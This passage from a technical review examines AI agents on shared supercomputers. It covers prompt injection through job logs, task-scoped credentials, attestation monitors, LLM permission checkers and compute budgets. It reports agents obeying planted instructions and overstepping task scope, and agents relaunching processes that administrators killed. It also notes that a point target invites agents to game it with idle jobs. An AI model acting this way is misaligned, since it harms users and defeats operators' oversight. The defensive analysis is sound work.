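- scientific files, such as results, metadata and README files
- job output, error messages and accounting notes
- the descriptions or output of software tools
- shared scratch space and caches, where text can sit until a later agent reads it
- messages and files from other agents

An agent can't protect itself by ignoring all of this material, because the log also contains the evidence it needs to repair the job. Applying Li's comparison to the example shows that the usual controls don't solve the problem either.

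| Control | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The user's identity | Whether the action came from the user's request or the planted text |
| File permissions | That the account may read project B | Whether project B has anything to do with the failed job |
| Quotas and job accounting | How much computing the account has used | Whether the user wanted the extra job |
| Action log | What the agent did | Whether it was following the request or the planted text |
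| Network monitoring | Where data went | Whether an ordinary request to the model contained project B's data |

These controls still limit the damage, because a quota caps how much compute the unrelated job can use, and permissions keep the agent out of projects the researcher doesn't belong to. A separate identity wouldn't help much by itself. If the agent had its own name but the researcher's permissions, the cluster would still allow the intrusion into project B, though it would record it more accurately.

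### Permission for one task

Li's main remedy is task-scoped authority, permission to use only the resources the current task needs. One way to provide it is a token, a short-lived digital credential that the agent presents with each request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes tokens that identify both the user who delegated the work and the agent doing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes adding the task, the permitted tools and network destinations, a budget and an expiry time. For the researcher with the heat program, a token might contain the following.

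| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| User and agent | The researcher, and this one agent session |
| Task | Find out why job 469 stopped at step 600 |
| Files | Read and write in the heat directory only |
| Jobs | Debug partition, at most two nodes for ten minutes each |
| Budget | 5 node-hours |
| Network | The model's server only |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today |

If planted text then sent the agent to project B, the filesystem would deny it access. The agent could still ruin the heat program or waste 15 test jobs, but the researcher would know the worst case in advance.

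Li's second remedy is to label text by source, so that the agent software can distinguish the parts of a prompt that came from the user, a file, a tool or another agent. Zheng and colleagues suggest tracking how outside text influences later decisions, and allowing privileged actions, such as changing file permissions, only when they are authorised by a source that outside text has not influenced. The agent could then learn from a log that a job ran out of time, but could not treat the log as permission to read project B. Attaching labels is easy, but tracking the influence of labelled text is hard because a model draws on its whole prompt when it chooses an action. A cautious system would have to treat every decision after the agent reads its first log as influenced by that log, and would soon be asking the user about most privileged actions.

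Outside supercomputing, *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested task-scoped authority on five small language models that handled files, calendars, mail and payments. After a model read planted text, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and submitted it both with a broad credential and with credentials limited to the task. The service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with the broad credential, depending on the model, and in none with the limited credentials. The design nearly guaranteed that last result, because the same list of permitted actions determined which requests counted as harmful and which the limited credentials allowed. The more informative findings are that the limits blocked no permitted request and that the models continued safely after a refusal in 54% to 100% of cases.

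*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a weaker arrangement, in which a second language model approves or blocks the agent's actions on the user's behalf. The study tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, including cancelling jobs. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that fell outside the task. Most of these errors occurred because the rules were unstated. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's commands, such as a rule that only the user's own files could be deleted.

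Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying whose objects the agent could change, and where. On the same recorded actions, wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a busy researcher's would be, and nobody was attacking the agents. Even so, this is good evidence that many agents overstep because nobody has told them the limits of the task.

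The checkers' remaining errors are a reason to enforce the boundary with fixed rules. Codex's checker approved some actions it had identified as unauthorised, usually because it rated the possible damage as small or reversible. Checkers can also lack the information to judge a job cancellation. A command to cancel job 469 contains only a number, so a checker needs the earlier queue listing to identify the job's owner. In a test across nine models, checkers given the rules but not the listing wrongly approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the listing. A scheduler already records who owns each job, so it could block these cancellations without inferring ownership.

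### The missing attack rates

None of these experiments ran on a supercomputer. Li's position paper defines the threat and proposes research but measures no attack rates. It announces a benchmark, TaskBound, that would pair each user task with a written policy and a fixed test of whether the agent broke that policy. The planned tasks cover Slurm actions, project directories and silent changes to scientific parameters. TaskBound appears to have had no published results by early December 2026.

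*AOBench*, a benchmark for agents on supercomputers, fails any agent that violates its permissions. But those permissions depend on the role of the person asking, so the researcher in Li's example would be entitled to both projects.

The closest measurement is in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026), which tested a launch gate made by Metere's company, Enclawed. The gate compares each job request with a list of allowed programs, accounts and sizes, and refuses anything it can't fully parse. Sixteen agents attempted 24 job launches in response to planted instructions, and the gate refused all 24 while allowing 108 legitimate ones. These attempts show that agents with access to job commands sometimes obey planted text. Because the gate enforces a general policy, it would still let a hijacked agent start an allowed program on the wrong data.

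### Evidence sent every second

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, November 2026) proposes checking an agent's behaviour while it works. Attestation usually means that a computer sends signed proof of the software it is running, and the paper extends this to what an agent does. A monitor on the compute node records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts, its network connections and how much data it moves. Every second, the monitor signs this record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with a task profile tied to the agent's Slurm job number. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system can slow the agent down, remove its access to files, suspend its job or end it.

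The centre therefore has to trust the monitor, the scheduler and the node's operating system, but it doesn't need the agent to prove its intentions or even cooperate.

Li and colleagues ran four types of attack on one 256-core node, three times each. The system detected all of them, with a median delay of about half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the node. Those amounts reflect the small size of the test attacks more than the strength of the defence. A fast network can carry far more than 519 bytes in half a second, and even 50 bytes is enough for a password. In a separate simulation, the system missed one of the four attacks when it ran without its list of known injection phrases.

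The verifier raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. With so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would interrupt a busy agent many times a day. The result also depends on the profile, because the verifier finds no violation if the profile permits too much. Li and colleagues accept that people would still need to review profiles for sensitive work.

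### Research that changes direction

All of these systems need someone to describe the task in advance, which is often impossible in research. The researcher with the heat program may ask why a job stopped and learn that the fault is in a library in a colleague's directory, which the token doesn't cover. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, so the first grant has to leave room for discovery and still limit what the agent can do afterwards.

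Software that predicts which permissions an agent needs makes a fair number of mistakes. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had two language models predict the permissions for 100 office tasks at an invented company. One model withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks, and the other in 11%. Permissions for scientific debugging are probably harder to predict than those for office work.

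Tight limits can also make agents less effective. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under progressively stricter restrictions. Under the strictest, success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points and costs rose by 16% to 167%. But the unrestricted agents had full administrator powers, which cluster users never have. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18 points, about 15 of them from losing those powers and fewer than three from the further limits on files and network access. On a cluster, success rates may therefore fall only modestly, though the file and network limits raised Grok 4.5's costs by about half.

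One reply is to let the boundary stretch. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that an agent start with little authority and borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum that its owner has set. The extra permission expires automatically. Borrowing uses up a budget, and the price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of powers:

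price multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

One example of a forbidden combination is untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. An agent pays 1.5 times the basic price if it has one of the three and 3 times the basic price if it has two. The system refuses to give an agent all three at any price. The agent in the heat example could borrow read access to the colleague's library for an hour without waking anyone.

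Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the idea, and their example would have to be less strict to work on a cluster. Debugging a job that uses private data often means reading logs that others could have altered and then submitting another job, which combines all three.

### Several systems to change

A token helps only if the systems that receive it check it. The filesystem has to recognise the agent to keep it out of project B, the scheduler has to recognise it to cap its jobs, and the accounting system has to connect its usage to a person. Li leaves open which of these systems should enforce the task boundary at sites that can't modify all of them.

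Centres also can't simply give each agent a service account, the usual login for automated programs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that such accounts tend to have long-lived credentials and broad permissions that nobody reviews. According to *AI Identity* (2026), standards bodies mostly treat agents as running programs rather than users, and one industry group wants a register that names a responsible owner for every such identity.

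*PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system for building scientific workflows runs each agent under the user's own identity, with no service account and no change to the scheduler. By default, the user must approve every workflow submission and any change to files outside their workflow and data directories. This is much easier for a centre to adopt, and a person is still responsible for every job. But the agent has the user's full permissions, so apart from those approvals, nothing in the design separates one of the user's projects from another.

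Metere's runtime also works under the user's account, to avoid creating new identities, and needs no administrator rights or scheduler changes. But for important calculations, Metere advises running the job under a separate account that the agent can't use, because an agent that shares the job's account can rewrite the files the job is reading.

A centre could get part of the benefit with existing tools by giving the researcher a second login for agents, with a small allocation and membership of project A only. File permissions would then keep a hijacked agent out of project B. This would limit access by project rather than by task, and staff would have more accounts to manage, but it would not require changes to the filesystem or the scheduler.

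### Agents that users don't declare

Nothing forces a researcher to use that second login, and staff can't easily spot an agent that works from a laptop under the researcher's normal login. The attestation system wouldn't detect it either, because it monitors agents inside Slurm jobs.

Centres can make the declared route more attractive by reserving some services for agents with their own identity. These could include faster test jobs and automatic notices when a job ends, which would save researchers time. Researchers also gain from stating a task's limits. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex, partly because the agents no longer changed things they should have left alone.

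Some users will still prefer the login that gives access to everything. For them, a centre has to rely on limits that apply to every account, whether a person or an agent is using it.

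## Whether agents burden a shared machine more than people do

Giving agents their own limits is worthwhile only if they load a machine differently from the people who run them. The best evidence comes from Harvard, where Zheng and colleagues found that users who ran agents made up 19.5% of the people observed but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs, 42.7% of the GPU-hours and 29.1% of the core-hours.

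If all four percentages describe the same people, the average agent user submitted about 5.2 times as many jobs as the average person without an agent, and used 1.7 times the core-hours and 3.1 times the GPU-hours. Agent users' jobs were smaller on average, each using about a third of the core-hours and 59% of the GPU-hours of a job from someone without an agent. The extra load therefore falls more on the scheduler than on the processors.

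### What the Harvard study counted

During the 26-day measurement (July 7 to August 1, 2026), 1,611 people submitted 7,088,836 jobs, which used 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours. That is about 4,400 jobs per person, so the total almost certainly counts each task in a job array (a single submission that starts many similar jobs) as a separate job.

Zheng and colleagues combined scheduler logs for the whole cluster with process records from the login nodes. A monitor on those nodes listed running processes five times a second so that the researchers could trace each one to an agent or a person.

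This method misses some agents. The Kempner Institute tells its users to start agents on compute nodes, where the monitor didn't run. The monitor also can't recognise an agent that works over SSH from a laptop, so the study would drop that agent's commands or count them as a person's. Both gaps put some agent users in the comparison group, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

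The monitor also misses commands that start and finish between two samples. A command that lasts 20 milliseconds has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the data. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation but expect it to cause no bias. That seems right for comparisons of a single command, because a command such as `head` takes about as long for an agent as for a person. But agents run far more of these quick commands, so the totals probably undercount agents' activity more than people's.

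The study's other stated limitation, that the two groups are different people, is more serious. Researchers who took up agents early may always have submitted more jobs, or may work in fields that need more GPUs. The study didn't follow the same people before and after they started using agents, so it can't show how much of the difference the agents caused.

It is also unclear whose jobs make up the 55.8%. The paper attributes them in one place to users who run agents and in another to the agents themselves, and it doesn't state whether it excluded jobs that those users submitted by hand. The figures for the test partition, the queue for short trial jobs, suggest that it used more than one way of counting. Agents sent 1.07% of their jobs there, and people sent 0.29%. If s is the agents' share of all jobs, then compared with jobs in general, an agent's job was more likely to go to the test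 partition by a factor of:

factor = 1.07 ÷ (1.07 × s + 0.29 × (1 − s))

With s at 55.8%, the factor is about 1.5, but the paper reports 2.285, which requires s to be about 23%. Perhaps the larger share covers everything agent users submitted and the smaller one only what their agents submitted. Or one share may include a job array as a single submission and the other may include each task separately. Multiplying 55.8% by 7.1 million therefore wouldn't give a reliable number of agent jobs.

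### What short jobs and status checks do to the scheduler

The other comparisons concern the jobs and commands that Zheng and colleagues attributed to agents or to people.

| Measurement | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Median gap after a cancellation | 3.2 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| Jobs that end within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs that end within five minutes | 55.9% | 53.9% |
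| Median running time | 193 seconds | 278 seconds |
| Scheduler queries per submitted job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Jobs sent to the test partition | 1.07% | 0.29% |
| File-reading and editing commands per 100 job submissions | 432.7 | 15.4 |
| Same memory request after running out of memory | 3% | 40% |

A one-minute job makes nearly as much work for the scheduler as a ten-hour one, because the scheduler has to check either request, queue it, find nodes, start the program, clean up and record the result. In Slurm, a central program called the controller does this work, and how quickly it responds to messages depends on its load, according to SchedMD's *High Throughput Computing Administration Guide*. By default, the controller also keeps each finished job in memory for at least five minutes, and a third of the agents' jobs ran for much less time than that. SchedMD recommends shortening this period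 to a few seconds on systems that handle many short jobs.

The two groups are almost level by the five-minute mark, so they differ mainly in the very shortest jobs. These jobs use little computing: a thousand one-minute jobs on two nodes each take about 33 node-hours, less than a tenth of one production run on 100 nodes for five hours. They affect other users by slowing the scheduler. Zheng and colleagues report that Harvard's staff had already seen frequent rises in load from such rapid job turnover, but give no figures for the rises or for any delay to other users.

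Cancellations add to the same load, because the scheduler has to remove a job it recently accepted. A job that an agent cancels while still in the queue uses no node time. Agents resubmitted after most of the cancellations, which suggests that they were testing a script, finding a fault and trying again.

The test partition exists for this sort of work, so heavier use of it isn't wrong in itself. But centres usually set aside few nodes for tests, and a stream of jobs from agents can make a person wait to run a two-minute check. Running production work there is a clearer abuse. Zheng and colleagues saw agents do this but don't report how often.

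Status checks also go to the controller, and on average the difference between agents and people is modest. Most of the commands people ran at Harvard were scheduler commands, mainly to check whether a job had finished. Agents made 1.7 times as many queries per job overall, but among the users with the most jobs the ratio reached 14. Agents often write a loop that runs squeue until the job is done. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) reports processes that ran squeue ten times a second on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. At that rate, one loop sends 36,000 queries an hour, compared with 12 at the five-minute interval that NERSC suggests.

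Zheng and colleagues expect this traffic to grow faster than the number of agent jobs, because agents will submit more jobs and check each one more often. The ratio of 14 among heavy users fits that prediction. But the study covers less than a month, so it can't show how the traffic changes as more people use agents.

### What directory searches do to the filesystem

Agents searched the shared filesystem much more than people did. Per user, they ran about 7.9 times as many commands that walk through a directory tree, such as find, and 6.7 times as many that search the text of every file in such a tree.

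These searches burden the filesystem because they send so many requests. A search sends requests to list each directory, then typically two more to inspect each entry. On NFS, a common network filesystem, each request is a separate exchange with the server. A search through a million files can therefore send more than two million requests, even if it reads very little data. Harvard's filesystems, like those at most centres, suit programs that read a few large files from start to finish.

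The difference in file-reading commands is larger, at 28 times, but it exaggerates the gap. A person can read a whole file in an editor such as vim and add only one command to the count. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it prints the file in parts with head or sed, and each part counts separately. Agents also used these commands to edit files and hardly ever opened an editor. The monitor counted commands rather than data read or requests that reached the server. Some of the repeated reads would have come from a cache, a temporary copy in fast memory, and put little load on the filesystem.

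Glenn Lockwood, who works at the data-storage company VAST Data, offers a plausible reason for the searching. His *SC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) argues that the models learned from developers who worked on laptops, and were then trained in virtual machines that nobody else was using. On a laptop, searching every file for a word slows down only the person searching. If Lockwood is right, a stronger model won't necessarily put less load on a shared filesystem unless its training also covers shared machines.

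### Learning from a failure, then forgetting it

Agents handled memory failures better than people did. When a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. Such a retry will often fail in the same way. Suppose 100 jobs each run on ten nodes for two hours before they run out of memory. If every unchanged retry fails at the same point, people would waste another 800 node-hours and agents 60.

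Those savings depend on how much extra memory the agents request. An agent that asks for eight times as much will probably avoid a second failure, but it may hold unused memory for hours, keeping it from other jobs. The study doesn't report the size of the new requests.

Agents did worse across sessions, when they no longer had the earlier error message in their context. The repeated failures seen among 57% of agent users reflect this. Of the repeats, 46% came on a different calendar day, and 95% came from a separate submission rather than from the first one failing again.

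But Zheng and colleagues give no matching figure for people, who also forget. The 57% also depends on how many jobs each user runs, because someone who submits thousands of jobs in a month has many more chances to meet the same error twice than someone who submits 50. So the evidence supports giving agents a lasting record of past failures, but it doesn't show that agents repeat failures more often than people.

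### Heavy use, trial runs and waste

Of these three, heavy use is the easiest to identify. Agent users submit more jobs and use more computing per person than other users, though some of that work may be their own rather than their agents'. Whether this harms anyone depends on how full the machine is. Over 26 days, the Harvard cluster's 2,000 GPUs could supply about 1.25 million GPU-hours. The jobs used 58% of those and about 47% of the core-hours. These are cluster-wide averages, and the newest GPUs may have had long queues while older ones were idle. Still, heavy use alone is poor evidence that agents crowded other people out.

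A short running time, a cancellation followed by a new submission, or use of the test partition can suggest that a job was a trial run, but none of these is conclusive. A job that ends after 40 seconds may have confirmed that a script works, or it may have crashed because a library was missing. Even a crash can be useful if the agent fixes the fault before the full run. Agents submitted jobs a median of 16.3 minutes apart, compared with 30.1 minutes for people. They return to a problem sooner, but this doesn't show that they solve it with fewer jobs.

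Readers can't tell from the published figures how much computing is wasted, because that would require knowing whether anyone learned something from a job or used its result. A high cancellation rate can even mean that agents save computing. Suppose an agent starts the heat program on 100 nodes for five hours, sees from the first results that the plate is cooling when it should be warming, and cancels the job after six minutes. The job uses 10 node-hours instead of 500, but it raises the agents' cancellation rate. Zheng and colleagues saw agents cancel running jobs soon after reading the jobs' output.

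The study's figures on idle hardware don't settle the question either. About 78% of the jobs left much of a GPU's processing power or memory unused, but that figure combines agents' jobs with people's. The closest thing to measurable waste is a status check that finds a job still running, which uses scheduler time rather than node-hours.

An experiment in Amazon's cloud suggests that a cancellation can also be a mistake. Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, asked agents to run scaling studies, which measure how a program's speed changes as it runs on more nodes. The programs included LAMMPS, the molecular simulation program that Chow and Li later tuned. An agent first looked for a good problem size on one node, then ran the program on up to five nodes. For each run, it had to start the job, wait for it to finish and read the result from the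 log.

Sochat and Milroy, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave the agents a way to be notified when a job ended, but the agents more often told the system to sleep for a fixed time. They chose longer sleeps as an experiment went on and often overestimated how long a job would take. In many other cases they read the log too early and concluded that an unfinished job had failed.

An agent that wakes five minutes late on its own rented five-node cluster leaves the nodes idle and wastes 25 node-minutes. On a shared supercomputer, the scheduler can give the nodes to someone else as soon as a batch job ends, so waking late delays the researcher but wastes no node-hours. Misreading a log could do more harm there, because the agent may mistake a healthy job for a failed one, cancel it and start again. This may explain some of the quick cancellations at Harvard. A service that wakes the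 agent when a job ends, like the one Xie and colleagues built, would prevent most errors of both kinds.

The experiment is weak evidence of how common these errors are. Sochat and Milroy tested one model, which ran a single job at a time and kept no record of earlier runs. They didn't report the total time lost or compare the agents with people doing the same task. Their cluster had no queue of other users, so the agents never faced waits of unpredictable length, which make it even harder to choose a fixed sleep time.

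### Reported disruptions

Boston College's *Andromeda Service Updates* (2026) gives the clearest first-hand account of an agent disrupting a shared cluster. The login node of the Andromeda cluster stopped responding twice one Wednesday evening in July. Staff traced the problem to an autonomous agent whose processes were using up the available processor time. When administrators killed the process, the agent soon launched it again.

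The college then told users not to let agents launch jobs or any other process. Two weeks later it reported that agents had started many of the processes on its login node and had often replaced those that staff killed. That node has only 8 processor cores and 96 GB of memory, so one large compilation could occupy all its cores. The same agents might have gone unnoticed on a larger machine.

Isambard-AI is much larger, with 5,280 GPUs in its main system and about 3,800 users, and its staff report several kinds of overload. According to Gilham and colleagues, the rapid squeue loops saturated the Slurm controller, and text searches across the entire filesystem saturated the metadata server. Hundreds of copies (up to 477) of ps, a command that lists running processes, overwhelmed a login node.

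Agents may not have caused all of this. The talk is about the challenge of agents, but the only item on that list that mentions them is the return of killed tasks, which also happened at Boston College. Isambard-AI was also taking on many new projects, from users with more varied backgrounds. In one case from the talk, a user built up about a billion files while scaling up a simulation, and the filesystem ran short of room for new files. Gilham and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the user's knowledge and in the centre's tools and limits, and don't mention an agent.

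Other notices warn about agents without showing that they caused harm. In April 2026, users couldn't log in to a Wisconsin server for submitting jobs. Staff hadn't found the cause, but CHTC's *[HTC] Unable to login to ap2002* (2026) reminded users that the ban on intensive commands there also covers their agents. LUMI warns of runaway loops and aggressive Slurm queries without describing an incident, and Case Western Reserve University's *hpc good conduct* page prohibits agents on login nodes because they often consume shared resources. The public record probably misses some disruptions caused by agents, since a centre that can't tell an agent's process from a person's will blame the person. At a supercomputing conference in November 2026, Lockwood found that some of the most sophisticated centres were the least prepared for agents.

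People and ordinary software have caused the same kinds of overload without language models. In May 2025, an administrator on the Slurm mailing list, Guillaume, reported that Snakemake, a widely used workflow program, was making excessive requests for job records. On the same list in January 2026, Emyr James linked a controller error to users who submit arrays of many short jobs. FAS Research Computing's *Slurm performance issues* describes an earlier stall on the Harvard cluster, which staff traced to a new Slurm feature that added load when many array jobs ended at once.

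Limits on query rates and short jobs would therefore be useful even on a cluster with no agents. Processes that come back after staff kill them are a newer problem. Killing a runaway script usually solves the problem, but an agent may treat the killed process as a failure to repair and start it again. Staff have to find and kill the agent program first.

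## Whether a compute budget prevents wasteful jobs

An agent can use up a project's allocation without slowing the machine for anyone else. Fifty hung jobs put little load on the scheduler or the filesystem, but they hold their nodes until their time limits run out. The usual remedy is a compute budget. How well it works depends on who tracks usage, how soon the total is updated, and what happens when it reaches the limit.

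### Three kinds of budget

The simplest budget is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "use at most 20 node-hours". The model has to count its own usage, and the limit holds only if the model remembers and follows it. A script can do the counting instead, but the one used in Nagoya read a log the agents wrote themselves and could show zero points after jobs had run.

The agent software, or a service that submits the agent's jobs, can enforce a second kind of budget. It can calculate each job's maximum charge before submission and refuse the job if the charge is too high, as Diamond Agent does with its credit limit for each site. But this budget doesn't cover jobs that the agent or its user submits directly with sbatch.

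The scheduler can enforce the third kind, because every job has to pass through it.

| | Written in instructions | Computed by agent software | Enforced by the scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | The model, or a script that reads the model's log | The agent software or a submission service | The scheduler |
| Which jobs count | Those the agent records | Those that go through the software | Every job under the limited account |
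| When the count changes | When the agent updates its log | At each submission, and when a job ends | While jobs run |
| What happens at the limit | The agent should stop, but nothing forces it to | The software refuses the next job | New jobs wait, and running jobs may be killed |

A centre's published balance is a poor substitute for any of these, because it may be up to a day old, as at NERSC.

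### What Slurm can limit

SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes the limits a centre can set for a user or a whole project account. Five of them matter most for agents.

| What it limits | Slurm's name | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The running time of one job | MaxWallDurationPerJob | Slurm refuses the job at submission |
| Jobs submitted and not yet finished | MaxSubmitJobs | Slurm refuses new jobs until others finish |
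| Jobs running at once | MaxJobs | Extra jobs wait in the queue |
| Total resource-minutes used | GrpTRESMins | Slurm kills the running jobs and starts no more |
| Resource-minutes that running jobs could still use | GrpTRESRunMins | New jobs wait until others finish |

A resource-minute is one minute of a processor, a GPU or another resource that Slurm tracks. Only GrpTRESMins caps the total resource-minutes used. An agent with a limit of one running job can still run one job after another all week. Limiting the number of jobs does slow the loss. With a limit of four running jobs, the 50 hung jobs in the earlier example would use 56 node-hours overnight instead of 700.

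By default, Slurm starts jobs as long as past usage is below the GrpTRESMins limit, and it kills them if usage reaches the limit while they are running. A centre can prevent this with the "safe" setting. Slurm then starts a job only if the remaining allowance is enough for the job to finish, and it never kills a running job for exceeding the limit, even if an administrator lowers the limit later. Limits on users and accounts take effect only after the centre turns on enforcement, which is off by default.

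A hard limit can also be looser than it looks. Slurm gradually discounts past usage, at a rate set by a half-life. The steady use that this allows is:

daily use = cap × 0.693 ÷ half-life in days

With a cap of 1,000 node-hours and a half-life of seven days for past usage, a group that used all 1,000 at once could then use about 99 a day, for a total of nearly 3,800 in four weeks. A centre that wants a fixed total can turn off the discounting for a quality of service (QOS), a class of jobs with its own limits.

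Two other gaps come from how Slurm counts jobs. A centre can make time in one QOS count double, half or not at all, so an agent that moves its jobs to a QOS with zero weight adds nothing to the total. And a limit on a particular GPU model doesn't apply to a job that requests a GPU without naming a model, even if Slurm then assigns it the limited one. SchedMD suggests a submission script that rejects such requests.

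### Five jobs that each fit the budget

Take an invented example. A project has a cap of 1,000 points and has spent 700. A node-hour costs 10 points. An agent has five jobs in the queue, and each asks for four nodes for two hours, so the most each can cost is:

4 nodes × 2 hours × 10 points = 80 points

A check that counts only past spending shows 300 points left and allows the first job. It allows the other four for the same reason, because none of the jobs has used any points yet. If all five run for the full two hours, they use 400 points and bring total spending to 1,100.

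The check therefore has to include commitments, meaning the most that the jobs it has already allowed could still cost:

spent + committed + new job's maximum charge ≤ cap

| Job | Spent | Committed | New job | Possible total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0 | 80 | 780 | Allow |
| 2 | 700 | 80 | 80 | 860 | Allow |
| 3 | 700 | 160 | 80 | 940 | Allow |
| 4 | 700 | 240 | 80 | 1,020 | Wait |
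| 5 | 700 | 240 | 80 | 1,020 | Wait |

Suppose the first three jobs finish after one hour. Each uses 40 points, so total use rises to 820 and no points remain committed. The last two jobs can then run, because they can raise the total to at most 980. The check also has to read the balance and record the new commitment in a single step. Otherwise, two agents that submit at the same moment could claim the same 300 points.

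A scheduler can keep spending near the cap and still waste the budget if it doesn't reserve points for jobs that are already running. If Slurm enforced the 1,000-point cap without the safe setting, all five jobs could start at once. Together they would spend 200 points an hour and reach the cap after 90 minutes, when Slurm would kill them all. The project would have spent its last 300 points without finishing a job, and the work would be lost unless the programs had saved their progress. With the safe setting, Slurm would set aside enough points to finish each job it starts, so three of the jobs would run to the end.

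Counting commitments works best when agents request realistic times. If the agent had asked for eight hours per job to be cautious, each job would commit 320 points and none could start. Some centres also charge for long requests. On the TSUBAME4.0 supercomputer, the Institute of Science Tokyo bases the charge for an ordinary batch job on this amount of time:

charged time = 0.7 × running time + 0.1 × requested time

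The formula charges a job that runs for one hour as 0.8 hours if it requested one hour, and as 1.7 hours if it requested ten. It treats any running time below five minutes as five minutes, so it also discourages the very short jobs that agents at Harvard often submitted.

### Jobs that outlast the agent

A time limit on an agent's session stops the agent but not the jobs it has submitted. The scheduler has its own copy of each script and can start it without the agent. If an agent submits five jobs at 5:50 p.m. and its session ends at 6, the jobs stay in the queue and might start at 2 a.m. By then no agent is running to read the first error message and cancel the other four, so the time limit may increase the waste.

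The person or software that ends a session should therefore also cancel its jobs. If the agent has its own entry in Slurm's accounting database, an administrator can take the drastic step of deleting that entry, and Slurm will immediately cancel all running and queued jobs under it. Lowering the entry's limits is not enough, because jobs that are already running will continue.

### What Nagoya's points bought

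Flow deducts 0.007 points per GPU-second. The Nagoya agents' minimum of 100 points, target of 500 and maximum of 1,000 allowed different amounts of time in different job classes, because the classes don't all count GPUs the same way. The class cx-share, which provides a quarter of a node, counts as one GPU, according to Flow's official guide, Nagoya University's *スーパーコンピュータ「不老」の概要と基本的な使い方* (2022). The other classes count as four GPUs per node, even if the program uses only one, according to Nagoya University's *2024年度名古屋大学HPC計算科学連携研究プロジェクト 課題申請補助資料 利用ポイントの考え方*.

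| Job class | Points per hour | 100 points | 500 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cx-share, one GPU | 25.2 | 4.0 hours | 19.8 hours | 39.7 hours |
| cx-single, one node | 100.8 | 1.0 hour | 5.0 hours | 9.9 hours |
| cx-small, eight nodes | 806.4 | 7 minutes | 37 minutes | 74 minutes |
| cx-large, 64 nodes | 6,451.2 | 56 seconds | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

In the runs for the revised paper, Hayashi and colleagues used cx-single for matrix multiplication and cx-share for the Himeno benchmark.

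For purchases below 500,000 yen, academic users paid one yen per point. The 1,000-point maximum was therefore worth 1,000 yen, or less than ten dollars, while Hayashi estimated the model fees for a 90-minute team run at $200–300. At this scale, limiting model use would protect far more money than limiting points.

A forgotten job could still have used many more points. Flow stops a cx-single job after one hour, or about 101 points, unless the script requests more time. A script could request up to 336 hours, and a job that hung for that long would use about 33,900 points, or 34 times the experiment's maximum.

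These rates are now mostly historical. Iwase, Udagawa and colleagues reported in *Operations of Supercomputer "Flow" and File Migration to The Next System* that Flow would close in March 2026 and that its successor would open in October. The successor charges 0.022 points per GPU-second, according to Nagoya University's *不老・弐 利用負担金*, so 1,000 points buy 12.6 GPU-hours instead of 39.7. A group that copied its old instruction file to the new machine would unintentionally cut its agents' GPU time by two-thirds.

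### Spending a colleague's share

In many research groups, the members share one balance. On Flow, up to ten people could share 100,000 points. A single cx-small job on eight nodes would use all the points in 124 hours, and cx-small allowed jobs of up to 168 hours. The cap would stop the group from spending more than it had bought, but one member's agent could use up the computing time of the other nine.

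A project-wide limit in Slurm has the same weakness, because it adds up the use of everyone in the account. But Slurm can also limit each user, and a tighter limit on the project still applies. If a centre capped each of the ten members at 20,000 of the 100,000 points, no single agent could take more than a fifth, and members could still use more than an equal share. This wouldn't protect users from their own agents, though, because a user's jobs and their agent's jobs count toward the same cap if they share a login. The user would need a second login with its own cap.

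### When a budget becomes a target

A minimum or a target gives an agent a reason to use more points, but a cap does not. The Himeno runs in Nagoya show that a target can be badly matched to the work. They lasted at most 90 minutes, and one cx-share job running for all of that time would use 37.8 points. An agent running one such job at a time therefore could not have reached the 100-point minimum, and four programmer agents doing the same would have used at most 151 points. To reach the 500-point target, they would have needed more than 13 jobs running at once for the full 90 minutes.

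The benchmark itself took less than a second, so 100 points would cover more than 14,000 runs if only that time counted. An agent could meet the minimum much more easily by submitting jobs that reserve GPUs and do nothing.

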